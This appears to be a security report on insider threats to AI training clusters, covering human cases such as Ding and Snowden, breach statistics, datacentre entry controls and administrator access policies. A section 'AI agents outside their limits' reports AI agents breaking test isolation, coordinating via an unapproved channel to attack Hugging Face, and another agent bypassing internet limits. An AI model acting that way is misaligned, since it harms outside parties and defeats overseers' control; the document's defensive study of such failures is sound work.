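The US Department of Justice says that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after he signed the statement. Suspending his account on 8 December would not have prevented this, because the files were already in his personal cloud storage, but a search of his upload history that day probably would have revealed them.

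Google's building records were also false, because another employee had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December while he was in China. Google's cameras filmed the scans, and the employee, whom Mint identifies as an intern, said that Ding had asked for them. Google ran an automatic check that compared badge scans with the network addresses of logins, and limited the network access of staff travelling to China. A colleague with a borrowed badge can mislead anyone who relies on entry records to tell who is at work, but a false scan in California may also expose a login from Beijing. The indictment does not state what alerted Google to the December upload.

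In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of those seven counts. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports an additional fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

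Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers had argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and on three linked firms, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested.

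Based on the rulings so far, Ding's case fits RAND's OC3 class, which includes insiders acting for themselves, better than it fits a state operation. He doesn't seem to have been an especially skilled thief. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling, in which the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although the same judge called it systematic and brazen at sentencing. The theft still went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with badge checks, two-factor login, monitored transfers and a team of security analysts.

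### Copying on the way out

Other technology companies have found thefts by checking what a departing employee had done. The US Department of Justice alleged in an indictment that a member of Apple's self-driving car project, who had agreed to join a competitor, opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days there in 2018. Apple found this in May of that year by reviewing the access logs of the project's databases. He was entitled to use those databases for his work, so the warning sign was how much he opened and when.

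Two lawsuits from 2025 allege that departing engineers took company files. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of copying confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device in July 2025, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying about two and a half weeks later, when it reviewed security logs. The chipmaker Intel accused Jinfeng Luo, a software engineer it was laying off, of downloading about 18,000 files in July 2024. Intel says its software blocked his first attempt, to an external drive, but he succeeded a few days later with another storage device. If this is right, Intel had a clear warning and several days to withdraw his access.

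### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu was an intern on the commercial technology team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. His position let him change code that other people's training jobs depended on. Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* summarises an internal memo in which ByteDance alleged that he tampered with this code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated computing resources. The tampering disrupted model training for a research project.

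The control that failed was probably the separation between users of the same cluster. Someone who only runs his own experiments does not need the ability to alter or stop a colleague's. Requiring a second person to review changes to shared code before they took effect might also have stopped Tian, but ByteDance has not published enough detail to establish which safeguards existed. It also has not explained how it discovered the interference. It dismissed Tian in August 2024, at most three months after the first tampering.

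Rumours on Chinese social media put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and said that it involved more than 8,000 GPUs. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", as NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports, and said that only one research project suffered. A rough calculation helps to judge the rumour. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 8,000 GPUs cost

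8,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 ≈ $11.5 million

for 30 days. Losses in the tens of millions would therefore require nearly all the work of those machines to have been wasted for about two months. That seems unlikely for a single research project, but ByteDance had its own reasons to play down the damage, and no independent figure is public.

ByteDance sued Tian, a former intern, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to the Taiwanese report *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* (UDN), the court found that Tian had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit his wages. That finding is narrower than one of deliberate sabotage. Tian says he shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. He has since founded an AI laboratory, which investors valued at $200 million.

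In both accounts, an intern stopped other people's work. The accounts differ on his motive, but that makes little difference to which access rule would have prevented the incident.

### Accounts that should have been closed

A less well-known case from Beijing bears more directly on standing access. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes the case, drawing on information released by China's top prosecuting body. An engineer, named only as Wang, worked in a technology company's department for AI-made short dramas. In July and August 2024 the company told the department three times to move its files from one server cluster to another, and said its staff would then lose the right to use the old one. Wang and his colleagues acknowledged the messages.

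His old username and password still worked on 3 September, about four weeks after the last message. He logged in, found that his own department's files were gone, and turned to those of the AI games department. When the system was slow to list them, he used the highest administrator privileges to start deleting everything in the directory, then went home. Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then it had destroyed 89 TB, including training data and the files of models the company had developed. Training stopped while staff tried to recover the data.

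Wang said he had thought the data were no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he had wanted to make room for the acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him in March 2026 to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and a higher court rejected his appeal. Wang was able to delete another department's files because the company had announced the end of his access without switching it off, and because his account had permission to delete files outside his own department.

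If prosecutors are right, the American contractor Opexus made a similar mistake over a period of minutes. Opexus runs software that US government agencies use to manage investigations and public records requests. Two of its employees, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, had access to the databases behind that software. According to charges the Justice Department announced in December 2025, Opexus dismissed both men in a remote meeting on 18 February 2025. When Sohaib tried to log in a few minutes later, the company had already cut off his access, but Muneeb's account still worked. Muneeb allegedly used it to delete about 96 government databases within roughly an hour. A minute after deleting one of them, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs.

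Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the incident put two software systems out of service and permanently destroyed some data. Agencies that had never employed either brother therefore suffered much of the damage. The case also raises questions about vetting, because the brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included unauthorised access to State Department computers. The more immediate lesson is that an employer should close every account before telling someone that their job is over, because that person may already be logged in and could do damage before their access is removed.

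Access that expired automatically would have helped in both cases. If the Beijing company had set its staff's rights to the old cluster to expire on the day of the move, Wang's password would not have worked a month later. An expiry date helps less when an employee is suddenly dismissed during an approved task, because someone still has to end the session.

### A systems administrator at the NSA

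Edward Snowden worked for contractors of the US National Security Agency (NSA), at times as a systems administrator in Hawaii. That job gave him access to far more documents than he needed to read. The House of Representatives' intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he began copying documents in bulk in the summer of 2012 and removed about 1.5 million. Snowden disputes much of the committee's account, and outsiders cannot establish how many of the copied documents he took away or gave to journalists.

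The failure was excessive privilege. He could search and copy across systems without a second person's approval, and the agency later had trouble working out what he had taken. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, and newspapers began publishing the documents on 5 June, nearly a year after the committee says the copying began. The US government charged him with theft and under the Espionage Act, but he has lived in Russia since then and has not stood trial.

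The access problem is the same whether one regards Edward Snowden as a whistleblower or a thief. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators, and the Defense Department's inspector general later audited it. The case is more than a decade old and concerns documents, but an infrastructure administrator in a training cluster is in much the same position as Snowden was.

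### AI agents outside their limits

An AI agent with authorised access can also misuse it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents could write and run code inside a test environment, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated. Between 11 and 13 July a large group of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

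METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. The agents therefore did the kind of damage that security teams associate with grudges or foreign payment, without having either motive.

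Both isolation and monitoring failed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August while it strengthened its controls.

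In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and disclosed the incident within five days. It also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

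The two incidents are better evidence about training infrastructure than most of the human cases, because they happened in a frontier developer's own test and training systems. They are hard to generalise from, because OpenAI had instructed the July agents to attack computers, and most agents that write code or start experiments have no such instructions. However, agents can work at any hour and in hundreds of copies, so they are more likely to find a security gap that one employee might never find.

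### The cases side by side

| Case | Access held | Taken or damaged | Control missing or failed | Discovery and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Designs and software for training clusters, as part of his job | More than 2,000 pages of trade secrets | Review of logged uploads; reliable entry records | Search of his upload history after he resigned; 19 months |
| Tian, ByteDance, 2024 | Code that affected other people's training jobs | Training for one research project, by ByteDance's account | Probably separation between users | Not public; at most three months before dismissal |
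| Wang, Beijing, 2024 | Old account with administrator rights | 89 TB of data and model files | Removal of old access; separation between departments | Maintenance staff; 17 hours |
| Akhter brothers, Opexus, 2025 (alleged) | Government databases | About 96 databases | Closing every account before dismissal | Lost data and failed services; deletion took about an hour |
| Snowden, NSA, 2012–13 | Administrator's access across many systems | About 1.5 million documents, by a disputed count | Narrower privileges; second approver | Newspapers; nearly a year |
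| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Running code in a test environment | Intrusion at Hugging Face | Isolation; monitoring | OpenAI traced it after the victim's disclosure; nine days |
| OpenAI's agent, September 2026 | Running code in a training run | Unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot | Limits on internet access | OpenAI; disclosed within five days |

Deletions by insiders took hours to discover, while copying took months. People notice that a deleted file is missing when they next need it, but copying leaves the original in place and working. Checkpoint theft would be slow to discover, as Ding's copying was, and a subtle change to training data might be too, since the training run would continue.

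The cases also call for different remedies. Prompt removal of access would have stopped Wang and, on the prosecutors' account, Muneeb Akhter. A second approver might have stopped Snowden. Neither measure would have done much about Ding, who still had permission to read the documents he opened. In his case, Google needed a better way to detect that documents were leaving, or to give each engineer access to fewer of them.

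### How common are insider incidents?

Individual cases do not show how common insider breaches are. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, compiles the best-known annual count of security breaches from investigations by its own staff, other security firms and public agencies. Its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 12,195 confirmed breaches. About 6 per cent are classed as privilege misuse, in which someone with legitimate access, usually an employee, abuses it. Money was by far the most common motive, ahead of espionage.

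This share is too low if "insider" includes stolen accounts. Verizon counts an outsider who logs in with an employee's password as an external attacker, and attackers used stolen or guessed credentials to get in in 22 per cent of the breaches that did not result from error or misuse. Verizon also classifies employees' mistakes separately, so the 6 per cent is closest to a measure of malicious staff alone. It covers all industries, where hospitals, banks and public bodies far outnumber AI developers, and does not measure how often staff with access to weights misuse it.

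The Ponemon Institute's *2025 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* put the average annual cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million per organisation and the average time to contain one at 81 days. DTEX, which sells insider-threat detection software, paid for the study. Ponemon counted 7,868 incidents at 349 organisations, about 23 per organisation in a year. It attributed 55 per cent of them to negligence, 25 per cent to malice and the rest to outsiders who had tricked staff or stolen their credentials.

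The average is high partly because Ponemon studied only organisations that had already suffered at least one significant insider incident. If only half of all comparable organisations had such incidents in a year, the average over all of them would be about half as large. The costs also come from interviews in which respondents estimate losses such as working time, and the sponsor benefits from a large total. The finding that negligent incidents outnumber malicious ones is more useful than the dollar figure, and it is plausible because everyone makes mistakes but few employees want to harm their employer.

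### Why the known cases are a biased sample

An incident reaches the public only if someone notices it, identifies a culprit and decides to sue, prosecute or publish. Each step favours some kinds of incident over others. Suppose that insiders commit 100 deletions and 100 quiet thefts, that employers notice 90 of the deletions and 20 of the thefts, and that half of the noticed incidents of each kind end up in court. The public would see 45 deletions and 10 thefts, and might conclude that deletion is more than four times as common, even though the two are equally frequent. Because discovery times differ, the actual public record is probably distorted in the same direction.

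Counts of recent cases are also incomplete because insiders can go undetected for a long time. An insider who began copying files in June 2025 and went unnoticed for as long as Ding did would be discovered only in January 2027. Investigators will find some of the missing cases later and will never find others. The counts also over-represent people who are leaving, because employers check at that point and have less reason to check on someone who copies files for years and stays in the job.

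Employers have reasons to keep quiet about the insider cases they find. A trial can expose the secrets it is meant to protect, worry customers and reveal weak controls, whereas a dismissal and a confidential settlement attract little attention. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers give regulators information about insider threats in a confidential annex, because a public version could help malicious employees. This is sensible for security, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident sharing near the top of their list, which suggests that even specialists inside these companies lack a full record.

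Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. They need a cooperative victim and evidence strong enough to convince a jury, and American prosecutors are probably more interested in a case with a link to China than in one where an engineer takes the same files to a local competitor. The mix of motives and nationalities in court records is therefore poor evidence about insiders in general. These records probably include almost no cases in which an intelligence service recruited an insider carefully.

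For these reasons the cases cannot show how often insider incidents happen or which kind is most common. They are much better evidence that a particular control can fail. For example, one engineer deleted 89 TB with an account that should have been closed, and that case alone shows that a person's access can continue after its end has been announced.

### Has an insider stolen a frontier model's weights?

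No public court case or company statement documents an insider stealing a frontier model's weights from its developer. Ding took designs for the machines that train models, and Tian disrupted training. Wang's deletion destroyed model files at a company that was not a frontier developer.

The closest known cases are leaks by people who had been given access to a model. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone put them on a public file-sharing network. Nobody has publicly established who did it. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an older model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. That employee was an insider if the term covers anyone with access, though they did not work for Mistral and the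 model was not the company's best.

Both leaks became known because the leaker posted the files for anyone to download. A thief who wanted a model for private use, or for a government, would keep the copy secret, and the original files would still be in the checkpoint store, so no files would be missing. The lack of a documented theft is some evidence against frequent, careless thefts by people who want attention or quick money, but much weaker evidence against a rare, careful theft.

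## Controls on entry to the building and the racks

Most of these insiders worked through a login. A person standing at a server can also pull out a drive or plug in a device, which no password prevents. Operators cannot rule this out by keeping everyone out of the halls, because servers in a large training cluster break down every day and someone has to replace the parts.

### How often a cluster needs repairs

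Meta's count of 419 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 dates from 2024. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta has since published newer figures. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 accelerators, again with 78 per cent due to hardware. At eight accelerators per server, the Llama 3 run had

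419 ÷ 54 days ÷ 2.048 thousand servers ≈ 3.8

interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, so the rate has fallen by about two-fifths.

Clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, for 100,000 accelerators. At the smaller job's failure rate, a cluster of that size would have only 29 a day, so either very large clusters fail more often per server or the two figures cover different events.

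Many interruptions can be fixed without anyone visiting the rack. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting the job on the same machines fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 accelerators. Lablup lists several other faults that need only a reset or a reboot, which an administrator can do remotely. The hardware failure rate is a better guide to the number of repair visits than the interruption rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing a repair by the vendor. If this rate applies to servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers (100,000 accelerators) would have 250 to 625 failures a month, or roughly 8 to 21 a day.

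Few of these repairs are urgent, because spare machines can take over from broken ones within minutes. If technicians entered the halls only once a week, about 60 to 145 servers would be out of action just before each visit, or 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of the cluster. A failed switch or cooling pump could not wait that long. An operator therefore can't forbid entry, but with enough spares it can schedule most visits, which makes unscheduled ones easier to notice.

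### One repair, from work order to exit

Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, each publish parts of their datacentre entry procedures. Together, the published parts cover most of what happens when, for example, a vendor's engineer comes to replace a server's failed memory.

A repair visit starts with a work order. According to Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security*, control-room staff validate repair tickets and authorise repairs. Under AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an approved employee must apply on the engineer's behalf, give a business reason and state which layer of the building the engineer needs and for how long. The order can often name a single machine. Meta's fault-finding tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 faults that Meta's engineers had caused on purpose. A precise order keeps out people who have no task,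 but it does not stop a technician who waits for a genuine fault in the rack he wants to reach or who can create a false ticket.

When the engineer arrives, Microsoft checks his identity document and gives him a badge marked "Escort Only". The badge opens no doors, and it expires within 24 hours if he leaves with it. Regular technicians have badges that open doors, and a colleague can borrow one, as the false scans in the Ding case showed.

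Biometric checks make a borrowed badge much less useful. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes a "circle lock", a tubular doorway that admits one person at a time, reads the badge and scans the eyes. Admitting one person at a time also prevents tailgating, in which someone follows an authorised person through an open door. At other doors, Google uses an alarm that sounds when the door stays open too long, but this might miss two people who walk through quickly together. Server racks don't fit through a circle lock, so the loading dock is another way in. Google separates its dock from the rest of the building and has a guard present for every shipment.

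Microsoft screens engineers for metal before they enter the computer hall, where cameras film the front and back of every rack. AWS requires people to badge out of its server rooms as well as in, so it can tell from its records who is still inside.

The rack is the last barrier, and in many datacentres it is weak. Google describes a conventional hall as rows of open racks where anyone on the floor can reach removable storage or plug in a USB stick. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, reports that operators have not traditionally invested in advanced locks for individual cabinets, and that ordinary keys are awkward when several people need access. Microsoft matches each key to a person's badge, audits the keys daily and forbids anyone to take them off the site. If a key is lost, Microsoft may have to change the locks on one rack or on the whole facility.

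Google removes or disables exposed ports on its servers and, in some places, encloses the racks. Sensors report when someone opens an enclosure or a server's case. If both happen together, the system can wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move its work elsewhere. In a training cluster, a false alarm of this kind could stop the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues put a conventional restart at about ten minutes for 100,000 accelerators, which at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour would waste

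100,000 × 1/6 hour × $2 ≈ $33,000,

plus any work since the last checkpoint. An operator could afford a few such mistakes a year. A genuine repair also opens the rack and the case, however, so someone has to tell the system to expect it, and a dishonest technician would choose that moment to act.

During the repair, the escort is the main defence against such a technician. Microsoft requires approval for maintenance equipment. Its asset-management rules let visitors have phones in the production rooms, but forbid them to take photographs or plug a phone into a machine. An escort can enforce those rules by watching, but unless he could do the repair himself, he may not be able to tell whether the technician is installing the right firmware.

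### Drives, exits and the entry log

A repair that involves storage needs extra care, because a single drive can hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. Large storage systems usually spread files over many drives and encrypt them, so a thief who pulls out one drive will probably get unreadable fragments. Operators still track the drives. Google scans each one's barcode from installation to removal, erases retired drives in a process with two independent checks, and shreds any failed ones on the premises. At Microsoft, two employees supervise storage media that leave the secure area. AWS lets no media out until staff have destroyed or erased them by a method in the US government's guidelines.

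These rules cover drives that the company owns, but not one that an insider brings in, fills and takes home. Microsoft screens everyone for metal again on the way out to catch this. The check is less likely to find a memory card, which is the size of a fingernail but could also hold a model, since the largest cards now store two terabytes.

After the visit, the operator can compare the entry log with the work order. If the order allowed one hour in one hall but the badge record shows three hours in two halls, the operator should find out why. The comparison can also cover rack alarms, the number of drives and any login under the engineer's name from another location. Microsoft keeps an electronic record of requests, entries and exits for this purpose. AWS combines its physical and computer logs only "on an as-needed basis", which helps an investigation but may miss a mismatch that has not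 already raised suspicion.

Microsoft keeps its camera recordings for at least 90 days, while Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. If an insider's theft from a rack went unnoticed for that long, the footage would probably no longer exist. A routine comparison within a week of every visit would avoid this problem and would take little work at 20 repairs a day.

### Contractors, shared halls and building sites

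The escort rule works best for occasional visitors. Guards, electricians and cleaners who come every day may work for contractors and still have their own badges. Microsoft also lets managers approve an "authorized designee" as an escort instead of a full-time employee, so one contractor could supervise another. AWS limits permanent badges by sending even its own employees through the visitor process if they have no continuing need to be at the site.

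A developer that rents space in a colocation datacentre has less control over who enters the building. Other customers' engineers may be allowed to walk through the same hall, so the developer's own first barrier is the cage around its racks. Equinix, a large colocation company, offers a two-person rule for leased spaces, under which two people must present their credentials within a set time before the door opens. It also offers two-factor entry and controls on leaving, but all of these are available only by custom order. The two-person rule doesn't stop one person from leaving the other alone inside, so the customer also needs the exit control.

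When Google puts servers in other companies' buildings, it adds its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors, independent of the landlord's. This protects Google if the landlord's guard is careless or corrupt, but a small developer may not have the staff or bargaining power to do the same.

The published procedures mostly describe finished buildings. During construction, workers from many firms pass through rooms that do not yet have working badge readers, and a worker could leave a listening device in a wall or an unsealed opening under a floor. The risk continues after the first servers start. Meta's network for clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators spans several buildings and lets the company add more over time, so builders may be working next door to a running cluster. The operator can inspect each hall before connecting it, but the inspection has to cover hidden devices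 as well as building faults.

### The SL5 Standard's rules for buildings

Thiergart and colleagues' draft goes well beyond the published practice of the three cloud companies. It puts every system with network access to protected information inside a "Red Zone", built to the US government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require them. Shielding and filtered power stop eavesdroppers reconstructing data from stray radio signals or changes in the electricity supply.

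The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

| | Published practice | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | No general two-person rule for staff in the halls | Never allowed |
| Visitors | Microsoft: escort by an employee or approved designee | Escort by someone at the highest sensitivity level; all activities logged |
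| Phones | Microsoft: allowed in production rooms, with limits on use | No wireless devices |
| Alarms | Watched around the clock; no response time given | Response within 5 or 15 minutes |
| Racks | Google: locked enclosures in some places | Shielded enclosures for systems that process protected models |
| Approval of the site | Outside auditors | The company's own security chief or site security manager |

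The alarm response times come from the rules for secret documents. Guards have 15 minutes to respond if the material is in an approved safe and five if it is in the open. A running cluster can't be kept in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems right for a training hall. A fast response mainly helps against burglars. A technician with a valid badge and a work order sets off no alarm, so the rule that a second person must accompany him is the one that protects against him.

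That rule would need fairly little labour. If each repair takes an hour, 8 to 21 repairs a day would use 16 to 42 hours of cleared staff time, the work of two to five people on eight-hour shifts. Finding enough people who qualify would be harder, especially for repairs at night. The rule also fails if both people are corrupt, or if one of them stops paying attention during repetitive work such as replacing memory.

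Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks because a state might read data from the machines' emissions, and because an advanced model might learn to use those emissions to send messages. The racks have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion. Shielding does little against someone who is allowed to open the rack.

Thiergart and colleagues leave some of the biggest physical questions open in their draft, including whether weight enclaves need their own rack, room or building, and whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They also ask whether a company's approval of its own site is worth much compared with government approval. An outside inspector seems preferable, since a security chief who has spent years on a building has an incentive to approve it.

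### What operators' descriptions can prove

The cloud companies' accounts of these controls are partly advertising. They are good evidence that a company designed a control, and an audit adds evidence that someone outside the company looked for it, but neither usually shows how often the control fails. According to AWS's *Data Layer*, external auditors check more than 2,600 requirements. They may interview staff, watch camera feeds and examine door equipment, but AWS doesn't report the number of failed checks, lost badges or people who got in by following someone else through a door.

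Test results would be more informative. Microsoft reports regular internal and outside audits, and Google mentions year-round testing by its security teams, but customers would need to know how many testers tried to reach a rack and how many succeeded. Even a perfect score means little after a few attempts. If a site let in 14 per cent of intruders, the chance that 20 independent testers would all fail is

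0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so about one such site in 20 would pass without a fault.

Google makes the especially strong claim that an attacker who reaches a machine in its racks still cannot extract any data, because the system defends itself. Google gives no test results for this, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. A summary by Google listed a rule that opened rack enclosures only to people with a valid, time-limited reason, but its May 2024 document omits this rule from its list of controls without explanation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Google still applies it.

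These accounts also describe cloud datacentres in general. Lee found in 2025 that governments and operators had mostly treated AI datacentres like any others, with no separate security requirements. Physical controls at the datacentre may not cover every copy of the weights. Thiergart said in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although she expected developers to end this. Her guess, now more than a year old, was that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3.

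### Cost and building time

Physical security commonly takes about 5 per cent of a datacentre's operations budget, and 30 per cent in extreme cases, according to Uptime Institute's *Managing data center access* (2019). If other spending stayed the same, an increase from 5 to 30 per cent would mean spending about eight times as much on security and would raise the whole budget by 36 per cent. The figures are old and cover datacentres of every kind. Operations budgets also normally exclude buying the servers, which is the largest cost of an AI cluster, so the increase would be a much smaller share of the cluster's total cost.

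Time is probably a harder limit than money, because the SL5 draft's continuous walls and shielding must be planned before construction begins. A training hall also needs far more power and cooling than an office for intelligence analysts, and every cable and pipe that enters it creates another opening to protect. In her talk, Thiergart said that government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that engineers do not want to move to remote sites.

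For a developer worried mainly about insiders, the cheaper measures are better value. It can disable ports, lock racks, track drives, install one-person doors and compare entry logs with work orders in an existing building. A two-person rule costs more in staff but requires no construction. Shielded halls make sense only for a developer that expects a state to eavesdrop from outside, and it must decide on them years in advance. Even the best building controls do not restrict administrators and researchers who can access the weights remotely.

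## Controls on administrator access to the cluster

An administrator can open a checkpoint store remotely, without passing a guard or a camera, so the access software has to check her identity, supervise what she does and record her access. Google (2024) describes such software in unusual detail. The description covers Google's production services in general rather than its training clusters, and some details may have changed since June 2024.

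Google runs its machines under Borg, a scheduler that assigns each job to a "production role". A member of a role can read, change or delete all of the role's data and run code in its name. Permanent membership therefore gives engineers very broad standing access, a problem that any cluster operator has. Google has replaced much of this with eligible membership, which carries no privileges until the engineer requests them and someone else approves.

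### A request to open the checkpoint store

Suppose a storage server begins to write damaged checkpoints, and an administrator has to log in to find out why. The system first asks her for a ticket or incident number, because a note saying "debugging" would be hard to check. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter on Google's methods, explains that software can then compare the request with the ticket. Here it could check that the ticket is open, names this server and belongs to her. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google accepts only a reason that refers to an emergency in progress.

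An administrator has to prove who she is, typically with a password and a physical security key, and has to do so from a managed device, meaning a computer that her employer configures and monitors. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the system judge the user and the device together and give no extra rights to someone for being on the office network. These checks stop a thief who has only her password, but they may not stop malicious software on her work laptop, because its requests come from a managed device.

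Next, the system compares the request with a written policy that specifies who is eligible for each role, what the role covers and how long a grant may last. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an in-house tool for this step called AccessManager. OpenAI had connected it to GPT-4, which suggested a suitable narrow role when someone searched for a resource. This was a sensible use of the model, because people often ask for broad access when they don't know that a narrower role exists, and GPT-4 could not grant access itself.

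A second authorised person approves or rejects an administrator's request for access. In OpenAI's 2024 system, access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person and expired unless renewed.

Once an engineer has approval, the system can issue her a short-lived certificate, a small signed file that states her name, her role and an expiry time. The server checks the signature and the time, so nobody has to remember to withdraw the access later. Google gets the same effect by making the engineer a temporary member of the role, typically for less than a day.

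Administrators can run commands on a server without connecting to it directly. At Google, most engineers send commands through a "safe proxy", a program that accepts a fixed set of commands and records each one. It can let a harmless command through immediately, such as a request to show memory use, and hold a command that deletes files until another person approves it. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a shell, a command line that accepts any command, but only with approval.

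Recording an administrator's shell sessions gives limited protection. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many recording tools, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to follow. A log entry such as "restarted storage server 12" is more useful to an investigator than three hours of recorded typing. The record also has to go to a machine that the administrator cannot alter, or she could delete it.

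When an administrator's access expires, the system should close any open sessions as well as refuse new ones. Many servers check a certificate only at login, so a connection that she leaves open could otherwise last for days.

Someone later reviews the access that an administrator was granted. For Google's most critical services, a security team examines every grant, which is practical only because there are so few. Barrett and colleagues divide other reviews between teammates and a central group. A teammate knows the work well enough to notice an administrator repeatedly opening a data store she doesn't need, but may also be her friend. The central group is better placed to spot an intruder who moves from team to team. Google also uses these reviews to find tasks that lack a safe tool, so that administrators won't have to request access for them in future.

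### How much expiry helps

A group of 50 engineers with standing rights holds

50 × 24 × 365 = 438,000

privileged hours a year. If each engineer needs the privileges for four hours a week and holds them only then, the total is

50 × 4 × 52 = 10,400

hours, a reduction of almost 98 per cent. On average, about one engineer has active privileges at any moment instead of 50. A thief who steals one engineer's password and tries it at a random time has about one chance in 42 of finding the privileges switched on.

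The reduction in privileged hours depends on how closely the length of each grant matches the work. If each engineer's four hours of privileged work a week consist of two short tasks, and each grant lasts 12 hours, the 50 engineers have 62,400 hours of privileged access a year, six times as many as they use. Shorter grants reduce that excess but interrupt people whose repairs take longer than expected. One compromise is to set a short default length and make renewal easy while the ticket is open.

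Expiring access hinders a patient intruder much less than these figures suggest. Malicious software on an engineer's laptop can wait a few days for her next grant and use it while she does. A four-hour grant is also long enough to steal data, since Lablup's cluster could read two terabytes from storage in about nine seconds. Expiry mainly protects against stolen passwords, forgotten accounts and opportunists.

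### What a second approver adds

Two-person approval is meant for the dishonest administrator, who can simply wait for a genuine task. Suppose 20 custodians have authority over the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, whether through a bribe, a threat or a stolen account. If any of them can act alone, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is

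1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

If two must agree, the attacker needs at least two of the 20, which has a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.017.

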